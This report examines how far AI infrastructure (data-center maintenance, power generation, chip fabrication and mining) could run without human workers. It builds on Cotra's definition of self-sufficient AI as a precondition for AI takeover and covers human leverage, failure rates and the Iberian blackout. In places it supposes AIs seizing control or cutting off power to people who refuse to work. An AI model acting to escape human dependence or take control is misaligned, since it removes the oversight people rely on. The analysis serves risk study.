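# From data-center upkeep to a closed chip supply: the steps by which AI infrastructure could come to run without people

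## What would it mean for AI to keep itself running without people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents are software that runs on computers in large buildings called data centers. The computers use electricity from power plants, and their chips come from factories that buy refined materials from other factories, which buy from mines. People work at every stage. If they all stopped working, today's AI systems would eventually stop too.

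Self-sufficient AI is AI that could keep running if there were no people. The term comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. One reason she is interested in the idea is that an AI that killed every human before it could run without them would also end itself, so self-sufficiency is a precondition for that catastrophe. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical jobs. That reliance also gives people some power, because they can refuse to do the work.

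### From a chatbot's answer to a mine

Most of the computing behind a chatbot's answer happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), but a good deal of other machinery also has to work. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds. That figure includes the accelerators, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, spare machines that sit idle in case traffic jumps, and the building's cooling and power equipment. A narrower count of the kind earlier researchers used, which covers mainly busy accelerators, gives only 0.10 watt-hours.

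Accelerators sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays. It has about 1.3 million components and 5,000 copper cables, and weighs roughly as much as a pickup truck. A rack in an AI data center needs liquid cooling because it gives off as much heat as 30 natural gas boilers, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA).

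A data center is a building that holds many such racks. It typically also has cooling equipment, rows of backup generators that usually burn diesel, and a substation that links the site to the grid, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for spotting these sites in satellite images. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Few people work in data centers permanently, but Fortune's *Inside today's AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites are never really finished. Builders add new phases over decades and refit old halls for new hardware, so the number of workers rises and falls.

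The substation depends on transmission lines and power plants, which in turn depend on more mines. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study of who controls each input to AI, points out that every way of generating power requires materials extracted from the ground. Gas and coal plants burn fuel that people extract, and nuclear plants need uranium that people mine and enrich. Solar panels contain refined silicon, silver and copper, many wind turbines contain rare-earth magnets, and grid batteries contain lithium and graphite.

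A company such as NVIDIA, AMD or Broadcom designs the accelerator, and a separate factory, called a fab, makes it, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains. Another step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Very few companies carry out these steps. By Akimitsu's figures, fabs in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, does about 90% of the advanced packaging, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns onto chips. Fabs also depend on suppliers of materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO for silicon wafers, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo for the light-sensitive coatings called photoresists, and Linde and Air Liquide for high-purity gases.

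The length of the list matters because lacking a cheap, obscure material can stop production as surely as lacking an expensive machine. Akimitsu argues that price, the usual worry when one supplier dominates a market, hardly matters for the minerals in AI hardware. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times 1%. If the metal gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add 0.1% to that cost. But a factory with no gallium cannot make that chip, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, as a byproduct of refining alumina. For an AI with no people to trade with, the whole problem is missing inputs.

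It helps to sort this work into four tiers.

| Tier | What it supplies | Human work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center maintenance | Working servers, cooling, networks and backup power | Finding and swapping failed parts, servicing pumps and generators, refitting halls |
| Power generation | Steady electricity, delivered to the site | Running and repairing plants, lines and substations; supplying fuel |
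| Chip fabrication | Accelerators, memory and other chips | Tuning and repairing production machines, often with know-how that nobody has written down |
| Mining and materials | Fuel, metals, wafers, gases and chemicals, and the basis of all equipment | Digging, refining, hauling, and making specialized supplies and machines |

If robots take over this work, people or machines must also maintain the robots. All four tiers need this maintenance, because a robot that replaces a lineman or a miner has motors and joints that wear out.

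The tiers also depend on one another. Fabs and refineries need electricity, power plants need metals and chips, and mines need machines that contain all of these. Clara Collier pressed Cotra on this point while moderating her debate with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Collier said, in effect, that the chip industry is easy to picture, but it is hard to say where it ends and the rest of the economy begins. Cotra did not draw that line, but answered that general-purpose robots would have to cover the many odd jobs involved. The four tiers are a convenience, and some necessary work, such as shipping, roads, and tire manufacturing, fits them only loosely.

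### Cotra's definition

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that would let the AIs keep making copies of themselves, up to hard physical limits, if every human died at once. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

She proposed this milestone out of some impatience with another, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." People had been arguing over whether existing models already qualified, and the argument was largely about what the words meant. Whether a civilization of machines would survive the death of everyone on Earth is a clearer question.

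One of the definition's two parts is resisting decay, which Cotra compares to what a living body does all the time. The AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment that keeps them running. With hardware like today's, that means directing large numbers of robots to look after power systems, chips and buildings.

The other part is making more copies. AIs could do some of this without new hardware, by shrinking themselves into smaller models or writing more efficient code so that more copies fit on the chips they have. A population of AIs could therefore grow for a while even as its machines were failing. Once these efficiency gains ran out, growth would require mining quartz, making wafers, etching chips, and constructing buildings and power sources. Over long periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for exhausted materials, cope with heat and pollution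 from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects all this to require science well beyond what people know now.

Intelligence alone would not make AI systems self-sufficient. They could be capable of running every power plant in the world through robots while people still built and maintained the plants because nobody had handed the job over. If everyone then died, the AIs would know how to do the repairs but have too few robots to do them, and they might not manage to build enough before the grid failed. Cotra allows that they might find some clever way out, but by her definition they would not have been self-sufficient on the day people died.

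Cotra's definition mixes a fact about AI with facts about investment and business habits. Some readers will see this as a flaw, but Cotra regards it as an advantage because it exposes an important disagreement about how long deployment will lag behind capability. She expects the delay to be modest, with AI companies, fabs and equipment makers racing to automate their own operations once AI can do the work.

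It works less well in borderline cases. Cotra herself foresees an ambiguous period in which machines do most of the work, people do bits and pieces, and nobody can say how replaceable those people are. She therefore also suggests estimating how many people a given population of AIs needs and how much expertise those people must have. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but calls for someone to map the whole system and find out.

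### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra gave a finer scale in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, based on two thought experiments that apply to any sector of the economy. The first removes all the people, and *h* is the share of output that disappears. The second keeps the people but removes all the machines, and *m* is the share lost.

Farming shows why both numbers are necessary. Cotra reckons that farmers would lose well over 90% of their output if they had to work like medieval peasants, without tractors, seed drills or combine harvesters, so *m* is above 90%. But if the farmers vanished, the machines would produce no food, so *h* is 100%, just as it was in the year 1000. A thousand years of mechanization has therefore raised *m* a great deal without changing *h*. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines each depend on the other.

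A sector reaches adequacy when *h* first drops below 100%, so that machines alone can produce something, however slowly or badly. It reaches parity when *m* first exceeds *h*, meaning that losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. People may still be much better at many tasks then. It reaches supremacy when *h* falls below zero and output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human who teams up with a strong chess program can do no better than accept all of its moves, and supporting the human costs money.

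Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to what she calls AI production, which includes chips, fabs, equipment makers, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Of the two, production is the one relevant to self-sufficiency. We can't infer *h* from the share of a factory's work that machines do. If machines do 95% of the work but the remaining 5% includes a repair that only a person can make, *h* for that factory is still 100% once the repair is needed. The same holds across tiers. Machines that could run the mines, fabs and data centers unaided would still stop if the power grid failed and nobody could repair it.

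Adequacy is also hard to observe. No company would hand over its operations as soon as machines could barely run them, so machines could reach that threshold without anyone testing for it.

### Running, replacing and growing

Machines could make some accelerators without people and still not make enough to replace those that fail. Suppose an AI population has *K* working accelerators, a fraction *δ* of them fails beyond repair each year, and machines working alone make *P* new ones. Over the year, the stock changes by *P* − *δK*.

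Existing hardware can keep running with no new production (*P* = 0), but the stock shrinks as machines fail. Good maintenance and a store of spare parts lower the failure rate *δ*, which only slows the decline. In a made-up example, a million accelerators that fail at 10% a year would leave about 350,000 after ten years. Keeping the stock at a million would require *P* = *δK*, or 100,000 new accelerators a year, and growing it would require more.

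Machines that made only 1,000 accelerators a year could not maintain the fleet of a million, but they could sustain one of 10,000 for as long as their output held up. Keeping up that output would also require replacing the fab, its power supply and its robots as they wear out. Cotra's definition requires still more, since copies that multiply indefinitely need a growing amount of hardware.

*AI industrial takeoff*, a series of posts that uses US government data to model an economy without human labor, distinguishes buildings and pipelines, which mostly weather and corrode whether or not anyone uses them, from equipment with moving parts, which wears roughly in proportion to use. Besides wear, official depreciation figures count machines that owners retire because something better has come along. An AI that was not trying to upgrade its equipment could keep those machines, so it would have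 somewhat less to replace than the figures suggest.

Long before modern AI, engineers considered the problem of a system that can run itself but not replace itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982) describes a NASA study from the summer of 1980 in which a team considered an automated factory on the Moon. The team reasoned that automation alone would not keep people away for good, because the factory would eventually use up its local minerals, break down or become obsolete, and a construction crew would have to return. The team proposed a factory that could build copies of itself. This raised the problem of closure, which is how much of its own materials, parts and assembly work a system can provide.

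The study's chapter on *Feasibility* set out a series of tests for closure. A robot would first build a copy of itself from parts that people supplied, and the copy would have to build another. Next, the robot would make other useful products. Then it would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. Last, it would get only ore and soil. The team expected each later stage to be much harder than the one before, because every new machine adds its own parts and materials to the list of things the system must make.

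The same team gave an example of how little "replication" can mean. If a row of robots is complete except for one fuse each, a working robot can reproduce, in a sense, by plugging a fuse into its neighbor. A factory where robots assemble robots from purchased motors and chips does much more, but in both cases we still have to ask who made the parts.

Human leverage is the power people have over AI systems, or over those who own them, because the systems stop or decay without human work. People keep some of this leverage until machines can do that work. A tier's buffer is the time between people stopping work in it and a serious fall in the computing power available to AI. Buffers can differ between tiers. A data center that loses grid power has only its backup supply, whereas the chips a fab has already sold keep running after it closes.

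## Can machines maintain a data center on their own?

Machines can't yet maintain a data center on their own. Software already finds most faults in an AI data center and shifts work away from broken machines, but people still do nearly all the physical repairs. Microsoft, Meta and others are testing robots that can do a few of these repairs, usually with a person watching. But a data center can lose many servers and still do useful work, so it could probably run for quite a while after its technicians left.

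### What technicians do

Some data center jobs involve no physical work, but others need someone who can look at a machine and work out what is wrong with it.

| Job | What kind of work it is |
|---|---|
| Finding failed servers, restarting them and moving their work elsewhere | Mostly software |
| Replacing accelerators, memory, drives and power supplies | A standard swap, once someone knows which part is bad |
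| Reseating, cleaning and replacing network plugs and cables | Standard steps, but fiddly, and the first attempt may not work |
| Tracing faults that come and go | Diagnosis, partly at a keyboard and partly by hand |
| Servicing pumps, coolant and chillers | Routine upkeep, plus diagnosis by hand when something leaks or seizes |
| Testing backup generators and batteries | Software can run many tests, but people do the repairs and replacements |

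Operators have already automated much of the first job. Cloudflare's *Autonomous hardware diagnostics and recovery at scale* (2024) describes how the company did so for thousands of servers in more than 310 cities.

Network repairs still need people and often take several attempts. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe how technicians at Microsoft make them. Each end of a long fiber link plugs into a transceiver, a small module that converts electrical signals to light and back. When a link fails, software issues a ticket, and a technician pulls the transceiver out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the cable, which may contain eight or more fibers that each need inspection. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces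 the transceiver and then the cable, which usually means laying new fiber beside and above the racks. The last resort is to replace the network card or the switch. Repairs usually take days, though some urgent ones take hours.

Many of these faults are hard to diagnose because the part still works, only badly. A speck of dirt on a fiber may interrupt a link at one temperature and not at another. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and faulty hardware can slow a job for much longer. Technicians also cause some faults. Pushing cables aside to reach a part can disturb neighboring links, which then need attention too.

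### How often the hardware fails

The best figures on failures come from training runs, in which thousands of GPUs work in lockstep and one bad part can stop them all. If *N* parts each last a time *T* on average and fail independently, the first failure comes after about *T*/*N*. *MCCL* gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs whose network links last five years on average. With one link per GPU, the first link would fail after about 26 minutes.

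Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Mycroft* (2025) reports 419 interruptions in 54 days of training, or about one every three hours. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.9 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

Meta has since improved on that. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. The fast memory packaged with each GPU was the largest cause, at 23%, followed by devices on the server's internal connections, including drives and GPUs, at 18%. Network switches and cables accounted for 5%, and cooling for 0.3%. Even so, the job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. By contrast, failures took up 56% of the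 training time for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

Larger clusters may fail more often than their size alone would predict. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the figure at 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of 30 minutes.

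Software is good at finding a server that has stopped. A Meta tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool maps which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the one blocking the rest. Meta's engineers tested it by causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

Chips that keep running but get their sums wrong are much harder to find. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* reports six interruptions from this cause during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and an estimate by Google of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In Meta's newer job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case the only clue was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's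 two trillion parameters. But engineers do most of this work at a keyboard, so a capable AI could take it over without a robot.

These failure rates also allow a rough estimate of how much repair work a site needs. At the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 22 hardware interruptions a day. Such a site might draw 150 megawatts, so it would have about 55 interruptions per megawatt per year. Some of these need only a restart, but the count also leaves out faults that didn't stop the training. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centers in space, estimates about 70 part replacements per megawatt per year, based on assumed rather than measured failure rates. A modest crew could handle a few dozen repairs a day, which is consistent with the small permanent staffs of data centers.

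### Carrying on with broken parts

Instead of repairing a broken server, operators can leave it in the rack, stop sending it work and keep the others running. Engineers call this fail-in-place operation.

Working around failed hardware is fairly easy when people are using a finished model, because many copies of the model answer requests separately and losing one does not stop the others. But a single copy of a large model may run across many GPUs, and if one fails, software has to get the copy running again without it. *ReviveMoE* proposes a fast way to do this, partly because failed hardware may be out of service for a long time.

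Training is harder because the GPUs work in lockstep. In the usual method, when one GPU fails, they all stop and the job restarts from its last saved state. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go into training. Their alternative divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, and each group trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the groups pool their computed changes. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue. When the group returns, it copies the current model from the others and contributes a zero to the pool for one step, after which it is back in sync. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, the stall after each failure fell to about 3 minutes, and useful training time rose to 80%.

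A failed group still needs a working GPU to replace the broken one, so Meta keeps some on standby. Hong and colleagues note that keeping a spare for every network link and memory module would be far too expensive and use far too much energy. A site that never repairs anything therefore loses capacity over time. But some repairs are not worth much. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators keep machines that have failed before out of large training runs, because those machines are more likely to fail again even after repair.

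Microsoft once ran a data center for two years without repairs. In June 2018, its Project Natick team sank a sealed steel cylinder holding 864 standard servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. The servers sat in dry nitrogen and drew electricity from the islands' grid. Eight failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft said the failure rate was one eighth that of a comparison group on land. The team thought the main reasons were that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and that nobody was there to bump into anything. The second reason fits Hong and colleagues' report of technicians disturbing cables.

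Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without anyone touching them, but weaker evidence about AI data centers. The cylinder sat in cold sea water and drew 240 kilowatts, or 20 kilowatts per rack, a small fraction of what a current AI rack draws. Microsoft had planned for up to five years without maintenance but brought the cylinder up after two, before the servers were old enough for parts to wear out.

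### What robots can do in late 2026

Hong and colleagues grade data-center automation from level 0, at which technicians do everything, to level 4, at which robots do every repair without supervision. In 2024 the team was working on robots between level 2, where machines do special tasks with a person supervising, and level 3, where they do whole tasks mostly alone. The team thought a fully self-maintaining data center was many years away.

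The team had built two machines for the network repairs described above. One reaches between the cables, grips a transceiver and reseats it. The other detaches the fiber from the transceiver, photographs both, cleans them and puts them back together. It inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If the machine cannot confirm that the parts are clean, it calls a technician. The team did not try to automate laying new fiber.

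Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, measured how well their robot reseats transceivers. The robot takes pictures, builds a three-dimensional model of the cables, and plans a path that pushes some of them aside. The planning succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The real robot, which also had to see and grip the parts, reseated the transceiver in 25 of 30 trials. Most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables are tied together. These trials used a single row of cables, and a real rack can be much more crowded.

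Microsoft has since gone further. *CRAFT*, the page of its data-center robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from NVIDIA's GB200 system. In another project, one arm parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm plugs in a transceiver. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets a goal of robots that handle hardware from rack assembly to rack removal.

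Researchers outside the cloud companies get similar results. For *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) built a test board that resembles a data-center rack. They trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber cable, clean its tip and plug it back in, using about 100 human demonstrations of each stage. Their best system both gripped and reinserted the cable in 76% of 48 trials, compared with 36% for a version with a single camera. They left every other port empty because their two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among neighboring cables.

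These success rates are too low for a commercial data center, which may aim to be available more than 99.99% of the time. A site that AIs ran for themselves could operate with far more downtime. If a failed attempt does no harm, the robot can try again. At least one of two attempts at 83% would succeed 97% of the time if the attempts were independent, but the real figure would be lower because a port too crowded for the first attempt will probably be too crowded for the second. It would be more serious if the robot broke one cable while fixing another. Sarantopoulos and colleagues say their robot generally left the neighboring cables unharmed, which is encouraging, but 30 trials is a small sample.

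Meta is trying out robots in working data centers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), citing WIRED interviews with current and former Meta workers, reports that the company has been testing two Watney Robotics robots on cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. These two-armed robots work more slowly than technicians and need supervision. A Kinova arm switches servers off and on, and ABB machines reseat parts at a site in Ohio. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80% of the work in some roles.

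The same workers said that Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and that their grayscale cameras cannot tell a green light from a red one. They also said people have to carry some machines from one building to another. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet do the intensive cabling that NVIDIA's GB300 systems need. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

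Robots are further along at moving heavy equipment. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes motorized carts that move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms. By August 2026, Meta had rack-moving robots at several sites.

Most of this robot work concerns cables and transceivers, but switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The network probably needs more repairs than that figure suggests, since traffic can often go around a bad link without stopping the job. Still, the biggest cause was memory in the same package as the GPU, and repairing that means replacing the accelerator, which a robot that only handles cables and transceivers can't do.

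Operators could make maintenance easier to automate by redesigning the data center. Large cloud companies use tens of different transceiver designs, with grips that differ in shape, color and stiffness, and Hong and colleagues recommend standardizing them. They also doubt that humanoid robots suit the work, since even human hands struggle to get between the cables. A data center built for robots might reach level 4 long before robots can maintain existing ones.

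### How long a site would last without staff

If every technician left but the power stayed on, software would route work around each failed server, and capacity would decline gradually. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% per month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Meta's figures suggest a similar rate. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them from hardware, which is about 5 hardware interruptions per 100 servers per month.

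If we treat these rates as the share of working servers lost each month, we can estimate how many would be left. The table also includes Natick and its comparison group on land, whose failure rate was eight times Natick's.

| Servers | Lost per month | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natick | 0.04% | over 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Comparison group on land | 0.3% | 96% | 93% | 83% |
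| AI cluster, low failure rate | 2% | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| AI cluster, high failure rate | 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% |

An AI data center would therefore lose half its servers in roughly one to three years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because some failures need only a restart and a few bad servers cause many of the interruptions, as Meta found with its corrupted numbers. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that operators also remove servers that are merely slow or look suspicious. An operator short of servers would keep those, and would use the seven working GPUs in a server where the eighth had failed. The estimate could also be too optimistic, because failures should become more common as the equipment ages, and one failed switch can cut off many working servers.

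A cooling failure could shut down an unstaffed data center much sooner. Cooling problems caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Meta recorded, but Meta had staff to maintain its cooling systems. In 2023 a dip in the power supply tripped the cooling units at a Microsoft data center in Australia. Too few staff were on site to restart them, so the building heated up and an automated system shut down servers to protect them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*. An unstaffed site with the same weakness could lose most of its capacity the first time this happened, perhaps within weeks.

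That weakness looks easy to fix, because software can restart a chiller if the owner has installed the right controls. Leaks, clogged filters and worn pumps are harder to deal with. Data centers usually have spare pumps and chillers, so the first breakdown does little damage, but if nobody repairs it, the next one may shut down a hall. A site prepared with remote controls and plenty of spare cooling might keep running for the one to three years that its servers can last. Robots that could replace pumps and accelerators would extend that time until the spare parts ran out.

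## Can machines operate and repair the power supply?

An AI data center might still have half its servers working one to three years after its technicians left, but only if the electricity stayed on. Software already does most of the moment-to-moment work of running power plants, and a capable AI could probably take over much of what control-room operators still do. But people still take turbines apart, replace transformers and repair fallen lines. If they all stopped doing this work, a data center on the public grid would probably lose power long before its servers wore out. One with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running for years.

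### Control rooms and repair crews

A gas plant that is running well needs few decisions from people. *Capital Cost and Performance Characteristic Estimates* (2020), prepared for the US Energy Information Administration, describes a large plant where one computer system controls the water, fuel and cooling and connects to the turbines' own controllers. Operators can run a battery site remotely, and many hydroelectric plants have nobody on site for much of the time. Nuclear plants keep a crew in the control room around the clock, though 404 Media reports that Rian Bahran, a US government nuclear scientist, expects AI will help run new reactors by interpreting their operating data in real time.

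Repairs take far more manual labor. The most advanced gas turbines burn fuel at about 2,900°F (1,600°C), which slowly destroys the parts nearest the flame. According to the EIA, a turbine in steady use needs a significant overhaul every 25,000 hours, or just under three years, and a major one every 50,000. The major overhaul of a big industrial turbine takes more than two weeks. Crews bring in cranes and remove many parts to reach the ones they want to inspect. The manufacturer GE Vernova sells an inspection that leaves the rotor in place, which it says can cut the labor hours spent removing parts by 30% to 40%.

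Turbines also break down between overhauls. Combined Cycle Journal's *7FUG24* describes a plant with four turbines where metal began flaking off near the combustors after only 5,000 hours. The plant twice replaced the rings that seemed to be at fault, then tried better materials. Each replacement required removing the whole combustor. The plant also used 61 of the ducts that carry hot gas into the turbines, and only seven lasted until the 32,000-hour service. A robot that could carry out the scheduled overhaul perfectly would not have solved this problem, because someone also had to work out the cause.

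Smaller turbines based on aircraft engines look easier to automate. Crews can cut a major overhaul to less than a week by swapping out whole sections, though people still have to rebuild the old sections elsewhere.

The four main candidates for powering an AI data center need quite different kinds of work.

| | Gas turbines | Nuclear | Hydro | Solar with batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff per megawatt | Up to 0.1–0.2 | Roughly 0.5–0.8 | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.15, plus battery upkeep |
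| Fuel deliveries | Constant, by pipeline | Every 18–24 months | None, but needs water | None |
| Hours between major services | 25,000–50,000 | 13,000–17,500, when it refuels | Often decades for the turbine, with yearly upkeep | No overhaul, but regular cleaning and aging electronics |
| Parts from specialist factories | Heat-resistant blades, rotors | Fuel, pumps, reactor parts | Custom turbines, generator windings | Panels, inverters, battery cells |
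| Likely run with nobody there | Days to months, depending on the gas supply | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | Years, with falling output |

The staffing figures are rough. EIA gives costs, not headcounts, so the upper limits for gas, hydro and solar are each plant's fixed yearly budget divided by $100,000 per worker. A large gas plant costs $12,200 per megawatt per year, which would pay for 0.12 workers. The real number is lower because the budget also covers supplies and service contracts, though visiting overhaul crews would add to it. The nuclear figure reflects the several hundred employees at a typical US plant with one large reactor. The figures make solar look better than it should, since panels average only about a quarter of their rated output.

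The estimates in the last row assume that the plant's surroundings stay in good order. Gas turbines, for example, could run for months only if the gas supply continued.

### What robots do now

Robots have made the most progress in building solar farms, where the same task repeats many thousands of times. The 150-megawatt farm in EIA's estimates has 487,500 panels. In 2024 the US power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts panels into place while a crew works alongside it.

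Robots in existing plants and on power lines mostly do inspections. Drones photograph lines and solar panels, and thin crawlers enter the gap around a generator's rotor so crews don't have to remove the rotor. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, developed a robot that rolls along live transmission lines and checks their condition. Chinese utilities go beyond inspection, using robot arms to connect wires on live distribution lines, but a crew still drives the truck and sets up the job.

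Nuclear plants use robots where radiation would harm people, but the work can be slow. At the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the owner used a remotely operated device in late 2024 to remove a piece of melted fuel weighing less than a gram. An earlier attempt had stopped because workers had put the device's pipes in the wrong order. Ordinary maintenance should be easier, since conditions in a working plant are much better than inside a destroyed reactor. But most of these machines only make dangerous work safer for a crew that still has to be there.

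### Why a grid is harder to keep going than a plant

A plant with one customer only has to match that customer's demand, while a grid has to match thousands of generators to millions of customers, second by second. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If it drops too far, plants disconnect to prevent damage to their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

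Voltage also has to stay within limits. It depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless other equipment absorbs that power.

On April 28, 2025, a failure to control voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the official account. Around noon the grid began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by changing power flows, including cutting exports, but this left some lines carrying less power and raised the voltage.

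Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* uses the same panel's findings to describe what followed. Shortly after 12:32, some large wind and solar plants reduced their output. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected to protect itself, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. Other plants disconnected too, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. Within about 78 seconds, the grid had lost more than 2,500 megawatts. By 12:33:24 it had lost its last link to France, and more than 50 million people had no electricity.

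Better automation might have prevented this. Spain had large coils called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, but ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest manually and ran out of time. The panel wants software to connect them instead.

But automatic equipment also drove the collapse. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The emergency system that cuts off customers worked as intended, but its designers had built it mainly for power shortages, and the problem was excess voltage. AI operators could react much faster than people, but they would also need accurate information about millions of devices. Spain's grid operators could not see many of the country's rooftop solar systems, and some of those disconnected as well.

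Restarting the grid took much longer. Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators began with black-start plants, which can start without it. They used these to power small islands of the grid, then joined the islands. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that Spain had eight islands running by 15:30. Several other attempts failed, partly because black-start plants wouldn't start, voice lines went dead and operators could not control solar output, according to Power Magazine. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

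The two countries had help that a grid without people might lack. Power from France and Morocco restarted regions where the local attempt had failed, and operators could send someone to a plant that wasn't responding. Software can open and close many switches remotely, but during a blackout substations need battery power for this. The batteries typically last for hours or perhaps a day, after which someone has to go to the substation. The panel recommended that grid operators and key plants have at least 24 hours of backup communications, but that minimum would cover only the first day of a week-long restart.

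Most of the grid's hardware still worked after the Iberian blackout, but a grid without repair crews would lose lines to storms and trees, and eventually transformers. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. In 2024 and 2025, US buyers often waited two to four years for one.

Turbines are no easier to replace. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas, 2026), a survey of power plants at data centers, reports that some customers for the largest gas turbines must wait until the early 2030s. Replacement blades come from a few specialist foundries that also supply new turbines and aircraft engines. Rotors last much longer than blades. GE Vernova's *An eye for quality* puts the life of a new rotor at 144,000 or 200,000 hours, or about 16 or 23 years of constant use. To keep running through these waits, an AI would need a stock of spares before people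 stopped working, and robots able to install them.

AI operators would have a much easier job if people disappeared, because they would no longer need to supply cities. They could shut down most of the grid and keep a few plants and lines near the data centers. They would have to do this carefully, because suddenly losing most customers would leave lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. If people were alive but refusing to work, AIs could cut off their power too, though those people could then interfere with the lines.

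### Could nuclear and hydro plants run by themselves?

One commentator in an online debate about AI takeover claimed that nuclear and hydro plants can run for weeks or months with nobody in charge, which is plausible for many hydro plants but doubtful for nuclear ones.

US regulations require a licensed operator at a reactor's controls at all times, but automatic systems could probably hold a reactor at steady power without one for days, perhaps weeks. In the most common type, however, operators gradually dilute the boron in the cooling water to make up for used fuel. An AI could learn to do that, although many older plants have controls that software can't operate.

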